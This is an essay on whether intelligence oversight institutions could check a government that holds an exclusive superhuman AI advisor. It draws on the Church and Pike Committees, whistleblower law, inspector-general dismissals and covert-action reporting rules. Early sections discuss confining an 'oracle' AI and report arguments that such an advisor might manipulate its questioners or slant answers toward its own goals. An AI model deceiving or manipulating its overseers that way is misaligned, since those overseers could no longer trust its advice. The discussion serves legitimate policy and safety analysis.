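# Legislative and Judicial Oversight of Secret State Capabilities as a Model for a Government-Held AI Advisor

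## What a government-held AI advisor would be, and what oversight of secret power means

Democratic governments have secret capabilities, which are powers whose existence, methods or uses they classify. They intercept communications, run covert operations abroad and develop weapons whose details few citizens will ever learn. Over roughly fifty years, they have also built institutions to check the officials who use these powers: legislative committees that read secret files, courts that sit in private, public inquiries and expert review bodies. These institutions developed in response to spying and covert action, and their record is mixed. They may one day have to oversee a different secret capability, an artificial intelligence that is far better than people at strategy, science and law and that only one national government can consult.

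A government-held AI advisor would only answer questions. Its holder would be the officials, usually in the executive branch, who decide what to ask it and who sees the answers. An overseer is a legislature, court or independent body with a duty to check the holder. Because the advisor never acts, the danger lies in what the holder does with the answers, so the history of intelligence oversight is a natural place to look for remedies.

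### A machine that only answers questions

Researchers call a question-answering AI of this kind an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined it as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had first suggested the name, according to the *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning.

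The idea of an AI that only advises began as a safety measure. A machine more intelligent than people might pursue flawed goals, and one remedy is to seal it in an isolated computer, where people read its replies and decide what to do. Armstrong and colleagues examined the physical confinement of such a machine, called an oracle, as well as which questions would be safe to ask and whether it might manipulate the people who talk to it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

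Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he compared the oracle with a "genie", which carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a "sovereign", which acts on its own to pursue long-range objectives. He thought each type could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately achieve. For example, an owner who cannot order an oracle to build a device can ask it for the blueprints and hire people to build the device. Bostrom also noted that someone might misuse an oracle that works as intended, and that the risk of depending on a single human makes it hard to tell which type is safest.

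Some researchers doubt that a harmless answering machine is possible. In an older argument reproduced in the same summary, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a system needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to direct its own search for knowledge and pick one answer out of all possible responses. If Yudkowsky is right, an advisor could slant its answers to serve a goal of its own. If engineers solved this hard problem, the political problem would be at its worst, because the advisor's holder would have true answers to any question, including questions that no official should ask.

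### How answers become power

A government already has soldiers, police, programmers, prosecutors, laboratories and a great deal of money, all of which an oracle lacks. These resources often achieve less than they could because nobody knows the best way to use them.

Cyber operations are the simplest case. To enter a foreign network, an agency has to find a flaw in the network's software, work out how to exploit it, and write the code. An advisor could do all of this just by answering questions in text, and the agency's staff would then enter the commands.

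Scientific advice can have the same effect even when it is further removed from any weapon. Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages depends on nobody being able to solve certain mathematical problems quickly. If an advisor found a fast method, a few pages of mathematics would let its holder read the traffic of everyone who relied on that scheme, including old messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the most sensitive American networks, warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting data to unlock once AI breakthroughs mature (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

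AI systems already do research of this type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used one of its models to find better attacks on two algorithms. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

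Strategic advice would be the hardest to see from outside. A minister preparing for a trade dispute could ask how the other side would respond to each of twenty possible offers. The same minister could ask which members of the opposition would break ranks and under what pressure, when to call an election, or which reading of an old emergency statute a court would probably accept. Outsiders would see the resulting speech, appointment or legal brief, and a government that had become unusually good at politics. Much of the advantage would depend on exclusive access, since an opposition with the same advisor could prepare its replies. This is why exclusive access is one possible route to seizing power.

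The size of the advantage is uncertain and probably differs by field. A government can quickly test whether a cryptographic attack works. Elections and wars depend on accidents and other people's choices, so even a very intelligent forecaster may have limited ability to predict them, and leaders have often ignored good advice. The case for worry is therefore strongest in science and cyber operations. In strategy, it depends on the assumption that much better advice is possible.

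### The nearest things in 2026

As of December 2026, no government is known to have a superhuman AI advisor under its exclusive control. The United States has the closest substitutes, but none meets that description.

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for companies that build the most capable models. Under the framework, a company can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", a label based on the model's advanced cyber capabilities. Officials measure those capabilities through a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the NSA decides whether the label applies after consulting other officials. The company can then give the government access for up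 to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together. The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

*New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, stresses that the order involves little compulsion, since the government cannot veto a launch and developers keep control of the timing. Earlier voluntary testing ran through the Commerce Department, and the note identifies classified evaluation by national security agencies as the new element. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still expects some pressure to take part. The order does not contemplate penalties for companies that stay out, but they may be at a disadvantage when they seek government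 contracts or early access to other firms' models.

The order's most telling feature for oversight is that it assigns every task to an executive agency and none to Congress or the courts. A closing clause also prevents the order from creating any right that someone could enforce against the government in court.

The same month, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a presidential memo called for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies and directed the agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries. The companies nevertheless kept the models. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reported that when OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, it planned a broad release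 but initially limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

The government's AI task force has a narrower remit than its name suggests. Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Five days earlier, Trump had signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so "super intelligence" here means AI of any strength. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) describes a planning body that must report on risks and opportunities within 120 days and prepare responses to AI-enabled threats while preventing overregulation. The Pentagon's chief technology officer is one of three vice chairs. The group reports within the White House, to Trump and the chief of staff, as Fortune's *Trump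 names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also notes. Its announced tasks don't include running an AI model, but it places the coordination of AI policy under the official who leads the intelligence agencies.

The episode that most resembles a secret answer from an advisor became public on 5 December, in a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to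 the public.

The public had learned of this in pieces. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to the newer standards. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the warnings left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how severe the threat was, and the coordinated statements of 5 December were an attempt to calm things down.

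Two companies and part of the executive branch knew of a flaw in the internet's security before the public did, though nobody has published for how long. The government used that knowledge to warn people. In December, private firms had built the models, made the discovery and kept the methods, so people outside the government knew what it knew. A government that preferred to read other people's messages would have had a strong reason to keep the flaw secret, and with its own advisor it would have had no company to consult.

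### Secrecy and the three branches

Classification is the system executive officials use to restrict information whose release could damage national security. In the United States they mark it confidential, secret or top secret, and readers generally must have both a security clearance and a need to know. The restriction often has a good purpose, because a published method for breaking encryption, for instance, would help thieves and hostile states. But classification also lets the people under scrutiny control much of what their overseers learn. Under the June order, for example, the benchmarking process is classified, so outsiders cannot check where the NSA director draws the line between one model and another.

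The executive branch runs the secret programmes and employs internal watchdogs, such as inspectors general. The legislature writes the laws, approves the funding and can hold inquiries. Courts decide whether the executive has broken the law, though usually only after someone brings a case.

Overseers can act before officials use a power or afterward, and many systems do both. Under prior authorization, officials must get approval from a court or other body before they use a power, as police do when they ask a judge for a search warrant. The FISA court does a version of this in secret for government requests to conduct foreign intelligence surveillance. In review after the fact, overseers examine how officials used a power. Prior authorization can prevent harm, but the approving body has to rely on what the applicant expects to happen. Later reviewers can work from the full record, though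 the damage may already be done.

An overseer knows less than the party it oversees, and that party controls much of what the overseer finds out. Political scientists call this information asymmetry. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, described a split among scholars over its consequences. Some assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, and conclude that delegating a power amounts to abdicating it. Others point to the extensive use of oversight and assume that this is enough to correct the problem. Neither assumption is safe for a secret programme, because the legislature may have no second source against which to check an official's account.

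An overseer who cannot test the executive's account may defer to it, accepting the executive's judgment in place of their own. Deference can be sensible, because a judge has no network of agents abroad and may do harm by guessing. But it also makes the quality of the check depend on the good faith of the people being overseen.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislatures have limited time for oversight and must choose what to examine. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two approaches. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, through hearings, audits and reports, hoping that the chance of discovery will deter wrongdoing. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch the agency, complain when it harms them, and seek a remedy.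 McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms because patrols use up time on conduct nobody objects to, while alarms direct its attention to problems that some voters already care about.

Later studies qualified this view without overturning it. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) noted that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, and that answering an alarm can also make a committee's chair look good to interest groups and constituents. An exploratory analysis in *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) found that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. But counts of hearings and letters don't show whether oversight changes what agencies do, and Selin treated oversight partly as symbol and signal.

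Fire-alarm oversight relies on affected people to complain. Hall and Miler (2008) repeated the standard expectation that disaffected interests will invariably do so, which is reasonable for ordinary regulation, because a factory owner who loses a permit knows it and can call a senator. But a person whose calls an agency secretly records does not know there is anything to complain about. An AI advisor would make the problem harder still, because people who lost out under a policy it had designed would know they had lost but would attribute the loss to ordinary politics.

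Oversight then relies on patrols, which depend on what the agency shows the inspectors, and on insiders willing to speak. In December the companies raised a kind of alarm, though they raised it first inside the executive branch. If a government built and ran its own advisor, there would be no company to raise even that alarm.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer of a secret power must know that someone has used it, understand the use, have a standard to judge it by, and be able to stop it. A body that does not meet all four requirements can still hold meetings and publish reports, but it cannot reliably restrain whoever holds the power.

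Overseers of a secret capability need to know about its particular uses. A legislator may know that an agency intercepts telephone calls without knowing whose. Each use of an AI advisor consists of a question an official asks and an answer someone reads, and neither has to leave a trace outside the room.

An overseer can have a document and still be unable to understand it. A House Homeland Security subcommittee has scheduled a public hearing for 10 December, *Not If, But When*, on AI and the risks to encryption. The witnesses listed so far come from two security companies, an industry coalition and a research institute, and none are from the NSA, Anthropic or OpenAI. Members may have learned more in closed briefings, but the listed witnesses may know no more about the withheld methods than the public does. Even a member who received the mathematics would need someone trustworthy to explain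 what it makes possible.

A standard is a rule that separates permitted uses from forbidden ones. Without one, an overseer who objects to what an official has done can only offer a competing opinion. The June order requires "appropriate" protections when a company lends the government a model, including requirements on use, but it doesn't specify any questions that officials are forbidden to ask the model during the 30 days.

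Stopping a use of the advisor takes legal or practical force, such as a judge's refusal, a vote to cut off money, or physical control of the machine. Under the June order, a company can decline to hand over its model, so it has a crude veto. A government that owned the advisor wouldn't need anyone's permission to switch it on, so a legislature or court would have to provide the veto instead.

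## The Church Committee and how secret abuses come to light

American intelligence agencies opened letters, copied telegrams and harassed political groups for decades before Congress seriously investigated them. In January 1975 the Senate appointed a committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, to find out what the agencies had done. Much of the present American oversight system grew out of the committee's work. The inquiry succeeded because it had an enormous paper record and hundreds of witnesses. A government's use of an AI advisor might leave far fewer records and witnesses.

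### Oversight on trust

Until the mid-1970s, subcommittees of the two Armed Services committees nominally oversaw the CIA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, legislators generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves. Many observers thought the subcommittees were too close to the CIA to be objective, and some called their attitude "benign neglect". Congress already had the power to hold hearings and cut budgets, but its members mostly preferred not to ask what the agencies were doing.

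In 1974 Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment, the first statute to require that presidents inform it of covert action, after legislators discovered that the CIA had withheld information from them about its activities in Chile and Southeast Asia. The amendment applied only to operations abroad, but the disclosures that led to the Church inquiry were about spying at home.

### How the secrets got out

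One important break came on 8 March 1971, when antiwar activists burgled a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed copies of its files to newspapers and members of Congress. One document carried the unexplained label COINTELPRO. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to learn what it meant, and in late 1973 the FBI released the first papers describing a programme to disrupt domestic political groups.

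Watergate, the scandal that forced President Richard Nixon from office, led to the exposure of the CIA's secrets. In May 1973 the agency's director, James Schlesinger, learned that the CIA had helped one of the Watergate conspirators before an earlier break-in. He ordered all employees to report any current or past agency activity that might fall outside its legal charter. The replies filled nearly 700 pages, and insiders called them the "Family Jewels".

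In December 1974, Seymour Hersh of *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists for more than a decade, in violation of its charter. *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, the U.S. Senate Historical Office's short history of the inquiry, describes his article as one of two events that prompted it. The other was the Senate Watergate committee's discovery in 1973 that the executive branch had directed intelligence agencies to carry out constitutionally questionable domestic operations. Former CIA officials joined senators in calling for an investigation.

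Politics also helped, because Nixon had resigned in August 1974 and voters that November had elected a Congress with little patience for executive secrecy. Ten years earlier, a similar story might have led only to a few private phone calls between the CIA's director and a friendly committee chairman.

### How the committee worked

The Senate voted 82 to 4 to create the committee and told it to establish the extent of any "illegal, improper, or unethical activities" by federal agencies. Party leaders chose six Democrats and five Republicans, mixing senior members with junior ones and conservatives with liberals. John Tower, a Texas Republican who sat on the Armed Services Committee, became vice chairman. The committee could subpoena documents and testimony, and its staff peaked at 150.

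The committee got most of its documents by negotiating. Church and Tower met President Gerald Ford and his security advisers and obtained a pledge that the White House would cooperate. The agencies often delivered papers late, but the U.S. Senate Historical Office describes the access as unprecedented. Internal reviews such as the Family Jewels showed the staff what to ask for, which mattered because investigators cannot demand the files of a programme they have never heard of.

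The discovery of Project SHAMROCK, in which the NSA obtained copies of international telegrams, depended on this sort of luck. Committee staff found a reference in CIA papers, gathered for an earlier presidential commission, to a New York office that the CIA had provided so that the NSA could copy telegrams. NSA officials were slow to discuss it. Press reports added pressure, and eventually the agency's retired deputy director, Louis Tordella, explained the arrangement to a staff lawyer.

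The committee held most of its hearings in private to protect sources and methods, but it held televised hearings on a few cases in the autumn of 1975. Critics accused Church of using the inquiry to promote himself for president, and he declared his candidacy the following March. Others argued that congressional investigations were damaging the agencies' security. In December 1975, gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Greece, outside his home in Athens, and public attention moved away from the abuses.

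By April 1976 the committee had held 126 full meetings and 40 subcommittee hearings, interviewed some 800 witnesses, and gone through 110,000 documents.

### What it found

The FBI ran COINTELPRO from 1956 to 1971. Its targets included Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the movement against the Vietnam War, and elected officials. The Church Committee counted 2,370 actions that FBI headquarters had approved. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired, and set rival groups against each other. In 1964 the bureau mailed King a tape made with hidden microphones and a letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself.

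The CIA photographed the contents of nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973, most of them at a postal facility in New York. The FBI opened at least 130,000 more in its own programme. The officials involved knew this was illegal. In a 1962 memo that the committee published, a CIA officer advised that the agency might have to find a "scapegoat" if the project became public.

Under SHAMROCK, which ran for about thirty years until 1975, three telegraph companies gave the government, without a warrant, copies of millions of private telegrams sent to, from or through the United States. A related NSA project, MINARET, searched communications for the names of particular Americans. The NSA's reach alarmed Church more than anything else he found. In an August 1975 television interview, reproduced in the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021), he warned that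 the capacity existed to "make tyranny total in America" and said that agencies with such technology had to operate under the law and proper supervision.

The committee also investigated plots against foreign leaders in Cuba, the Congo, the Dominican Republic, South Vietnam and Chile. It found evidence of at least eight CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro between 1960 and 1965, some of which involved organized criminals and poison. It did not find that any foreign leader had died because of a plot that American officials began. Ford asked the committee to keep this part of its work secret, but the committee published it in November 1975.

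The assassination inquiry heard more than 75 witnesses but could not settle a central question, whether any president had ordered the killings. Officials had practised "plausible denial", which meant speaking to presidents in euphemisms and writing little down so that nobody could later prove what the president knew. The investigators could reconstruct in some detail what CIA officers did with poison pills, but they lacked comparable evidence about the presidents' role. The holder of an AI advisor would probably also work at the highest level of government, where the decisions are made and the fewest records are kept.

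### What followed

The final report made 96 recommendations. Its main conclusion was that the agencies had undermined citizens' rights primarily because nobody had applied the Constitution's ordinary checks and balances to them. It blamed no single party or president, and traced the excesses to Franklin Roosevelt's administration. Tower accepted that there had been "intelligence excesses" and that Congress and the courts needed a larger role, but warned against unnecessary limits on the president's discretion in national security.

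The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created the FISA court and required the government to get a warrant from it for certain surveillance inside the United States. Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines to restrain the FBI's domestic investigations.

Presidents also restricted the agencies by executive order. Ford banned political assassination in 1976, and later presidents kept the ban. Jimmy Carter's order of January 1978 required intelligence chiefs to keep the two new committees "fully and currently informed". Ronald Reagan revoked Carter's order in 1981, but by then Congress had put the duty to inform into a statute. The statutory reforms have been more durable because a president can rewrite an executive order alone.

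### The Pike Committee

The House ran its own investigation, which went much worse. Its first chairman, Lucien Nedzi, also led the Armed Services subcommittee that oversaw the CIA. In June 1975 his colleagues learned that the CIA had briefed him on the Family Jewels two years earlier and that he had taken no public action, so his knowledge of the abuses had not helped the public. In July the House replaced his committee with a new one under Otis Pike of New York.

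Unlike Church, Pike focused on what intelligence cost and whether it worked. His committee looked at failures to predict events such as the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. He also distrusted negotiation. In September 1975 the committee published a short passage that the administration wanted to keep secret, including four words about Egyptian communications security. Ford cut off the committee's supply of classified papers and demanded the return of those already delivered. Pike eventually accepted a compromise that left the final decision on publication with the president. The committee later voted to hold Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, in contempt for withholding documents, but dropped the matter after gaining partial access to them.

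When the committee finished its report in January 1976, the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold it until the president cleared it. Someone gave a copy to Daniel Schorr, a CBS reporter, who passed it to *The Village Voice*, a New York weekly. The House then spent months investigating the leak.

Church got more from the White House than Pike did by treating it as a negotiating partner, but his subject also made cooperation easier. He was asking about past misconduct, much of it under earlier presidents, which Ford could safely disown, while Pike was examining how well the current government performed. An inquiry into a sitting president's use of an AI advisor would be closer to Pike's and would probably meet the same resistance.

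### Who raised the alarm

Since then, the public has learned of most large American cases from the press. A Lebanese magazine revealed in November 1986 that the Reagan administration had secretly sold arms to Iran. In 2005 *The New York Times* exposed the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, about a year after its reporters first prepared the story, and *The Washington Post* exposed the CIA's secret prisons. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans. Some members of Congress already knew about both NSA programmes but could not discuss them in public.

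Nearly every such story depended on a person with access who thought something was wrong. Sometimes that person used official channels. In January 2004 Joseph Darby, a soldier at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, gave army investigators photographs of guards abusing prisoners, and an investigation had begun before the pictures appeared on television that spring.

Inspectors general have also found serious problems. They are officials inside government agencies who investigate waste, fraud and illegality and report to both the agency's head and Congress. The Washington Times (2025) traces the idea to Watergate. The CIA appointed its own inspector general until 1989, when Congress responded to the Iran arms scandal by creating one whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and who must keep the intelligence committees informed. In 2004 that office completed a highly critical review of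 the CIA's detention and interrogation programme, but the review remained classified for years. An inspector general can see files that a reporter cannot, but the findings don't automatically become public. The CIA's director may also halt an investigation by the agency's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees.

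### The legal channel and its gaps

An intelligence employee who takes classified information to a newspaper risks prosecution. Congress set up a lawful alternative in 1998. An employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general passes it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. An employee whose complaint stalls may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions for contacting the committees securely.

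The definition of an urgent concern covers serious abuses and violations of law in running an intelligence activity, as well as false statements to Congress. It excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

In 2019 a complaint about Donald Trump's dealings with Ukraine showed how much depends on that wording. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. Justice Department lawyers disagreed, arguing that a president's diplomacy was not an intelligence activity under the authority of the director of national intelligence. The acting director withheld the complaint from Congress for several weeks, until public pressure forced its release. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what is urgent. That closed one gap but made the process depend more on the inspector general,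 whom a president can dismiss, as Trump did Atkinson in April 2020.

The other weakness is that whistleblowers risk reprisal, which the 1998 law did not forbid. Later rules do, but the executive branch enforces them internally, and an employee who loses a job or a clearance generally cannot take the case to an ordinary court. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, brought concerns about the agency's programmes to his superiors, Pentagon investigators and congressional staff before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. Their main case collapsed and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but by then his career was over.

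These rules would fit an AI advisor badly. Suppose a technician notices White House staff asking the advisor how to divide the opposition before an election. The question may be legal, and its subject is politics, so lawyers could describe the technician's objection as a disagreement about policy or argue that no intelligence activity was involved.

### Watchdogs whom the president can dismiss

The whole channel runs through officials the president appoints. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general. According to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the resulting lawsuit, they received two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. The eight who sued included the inspector general of the Defense Department,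 which contains the NSA. The White House called those dismissed "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" (Government Executive, 2025).

Congress had tried to prevent this. After Trump removed two inspectors general in 2020, saying he had lost confidence in them, it passed a law in 2022 requiring 30 days' notice and substantive reasons for each removal, but Trump gave neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that he had almost certainly broken the law, but refused to reinstate anyone. She reasoned that the president could simply send the notice and dismiss them again a month later, so losing those 30 days was not irreparable harm that would justify reinstating them. The case was still open in July 2026, with both sides preparing further arguments.

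Without the notice period, the dismissed officials lost a month's work, and Congress lost time in which members might have objected, held a hearing or asked what the inspectors general were investigating. The ruling left Congress without a practical remedy for that loss.

In January 2025 Trump also removed all three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. This left one active member, the Republican Beth Williams, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. Congress created the board, on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, to examine whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. After Snowden's disclosures, the board concluded that the bulk collection of telephone records lacked a sound legal basis.

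Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, had received emails asking them to resign within two days and refused (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). They sued and at first won. Judge Reggie Walton held in May 2025 that an unlimited removal power would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

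Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, put that ruling on hold in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The court explained that the law creating the board does not expressly limit the president's power to remove its members. Courts have sometimes inferred such a limit for bodies that decide cases like a court, but this board only analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten objected that without them the board would lack a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had put removals at other agencies back into effect despite similar arguments.

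The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a larger case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. On 29 June 2026, the justices ruled 6 to 3 that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. They overruled a 1935 precedent on which independent agencies had relied. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will. On the same day, the justices upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, citing its distinct history.

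*Slaughter* doesn't quite settle whether Congress can protect members of watchdog agencies from removal. The majority's reasoning depended on agencies' use of executive power, such as writing binding rules for private parties or suing them. A board that only reads files and writes reports does neither, so there is an argument that Congress could still protect its members if it said so clearly. No court has accepted that argument since the ruling, and any new statute would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The oversight board's case was apparently still undecided in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to side with the dismissed members.

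The Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules, which stop an agency from acting with too few members, among the tools still open to Congress. These rules can restrain a regulator, because the Senate can deny it a quorum by refusing to confirm the president's nominees, but they don't help a watchdog, because a president who wants it silent can create vacancies and leave them unfilled. Williams still speaks as a board member. In January 2026 she told NSA staff that the board's work and the agency's own compliance programme together build public trust, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, but one member's speeches are no substitute for a board that can issue findings the government doesn't want.

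### How many people have to know

People often argue that a secret known to many people cannot last, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that *n* people keep it for *t* years is then 0.999 to the power *nt*. A thousand people would have about one chance in 22,000 of keeping it for ten years, a hundred would have a 37% chance, and five would have a 95% chance.

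The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and the history suggests that the real chance can be much lower. COINTELPRO involved many agents in many cities and lasted 15 years, yet burglars exposed it, not any of those agents. The CIA opened mail for two decades. Participants often thought the work was patriotic or assumed that somebody senior had approved it. Agencies also divide up knowledge so that few people see the whole. According to Tordella, one mid-level manager at the NSA ran SHAMROCK and reported directly to the deputy director. A large number of participants therefore does not guarantee exposure, but it gives an inquiry hundreds of people to question once somebody has raised the alarm.

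An AI advisor could reduce the number of people who know about an abuse. Its existence might be hard to hide, since engineers, guards and electricians would have to keep it running, but few of them would need to see the questions it was asked. It would also replace some of the people who used to help plan an abuse, such as the analysts who wrote the options paper and the lawyers who looked for a justification.

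People asked to take part in secret abuses sometimes refuse. In 1970 Nixon approved the Huston Plan, which would have expanded burglary, mail opening and wiretapping against domestic radicals. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, objected, and Nixon withdrew his approval within days. Hoover was not a civil libertarian, and the agencies were already doing much of what the plan proposed. Still, Nixon needed other people to carry it out, and one of them could refuse. Papers about the plan also survived, and the Church Committee examined them in public.

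People would still have to carry out the advisor's suggestions. If it designed a campaign of burglaries, somebody would need to break in, and an inquiry could find that person. It would be harder to uncover a plan made of steps that look ordinary, such as a tax audit, a well-timed appointment, and a prosecution that the evidence more or less supports. Each official would know about one step and could honestly testify that it was routine, so investigators might learn less from 800 such witnesses than the Church Committee learned from one retired deputy director.

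However, the advisor could leave better evidence than any conversation. A president who hints to an aide creates no record, but a question to the advisor is already in writing. If such a system had existed and kept every exchange, the Church Committee would have been able to see who ordered what. Nixon made much the same kind of record with a hidden taping system in his office that only a few people knew about. The Senate Watergate committee learned of it in July 1973 because its staff asked a former aide, Alexander Butterfield, whether such a system existed, and he answered truthfully. Getting the decisive tapes took another year and a unanimous Supreme Court ruling, and one of the recordings had a gap of more than eighteen minutes.

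The Presidential Records Act of 1978, which came out of that fight, makes a president's official papers public property. In 2026 the White House was trying to do away with it. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported that appeals judges pressed the administration's lawyer on the limits of the president's authority over his own work documents. If the administration wins, a president who consulted an AI advisor could claim the transcripts as his own, then take them home or destroy them before any committee asked for them.

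## What the president must tell Congress, and what has been withheld

Since 1980, federal law has required the executive branch to tell Congress about secret intelligence work on its own initiative. Congress rewrote the rules in 1991, after the Reagan administration had hidden its arms sales to Iran, and tightened them in 2010. The rules are now in sections 3091 to 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. They are meant to let a few legislators learn what the rest of the country cannot. But in several major cases, presidents and agencies told those legislators late, told very few of them, or gave them false information.

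### The duty to inform

The president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including any "significant anticipated intelligence activity". The president must also promptly report any illegal intelligence activity. Agency heads have a matching duty to keep the committees informed under the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*. They must also hand over material that either committee requests for its work, including the legal basis for an activity.

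Vague wording narrows the duty. Agencies must provide information only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods "or other exceptionally sensitive matters", and an agency that wants to delay will stress this provision. A committee will cite another provision, which, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal statutes, bars officials from refusing the committees on the ground that telling them would itself be an unauthorized disclosure.

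What Congress is told also depends on what counts as "significant". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), a 2017 directive lets each agency decide which of its activities to report. The directive's examples include activities likely to have a major impact on national security, new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones, and significant activities that the president specifically directs. An agency generally has to notify the committees within 14 days of making a final determination that it should report an activity.

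### Covert action and the written finding

Congress set stricter rules for covert action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines this as activity to influence "political, economic, or military conditions abroad" when the government intends to keep its role hidden. Secretly paying a foreign newspaper to run certain articles would qualify, but secretly reading its editor's email would not, because the definition excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. It also excludes traditional diplomacy, military activity, counterintelligence and law enforcement, along with routine support for other agencies' open work abroad.

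The military exclusion is large. In 2018 Congress classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, partly to spare the Pentagon the heavier oversight required for covert action. The Pentagon reports these operations to the armed services and appropriations committees, some within 48 hours and the rest at quarterly briefings. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether the intelligence committees are told enough about them.

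Before a covert action begins, the president must approve a finding, a written determination that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president may decide first, but someone must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. The president cannot use a finding to approve anything that has already happened or that would violate the Constitution or a statute. The finding must list every agency that will take a significant part and specify whether outsiders, such as foreign governments or private companies, will too. Agencies may not spend money on a covert action without a finding.

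The president normally sends the finding to both committees before the action starts, and must later report significant changes to the action. The law also prohibits covert action intended to influence American "political processes, public opinion, policies, or media".

### Eight members, or four

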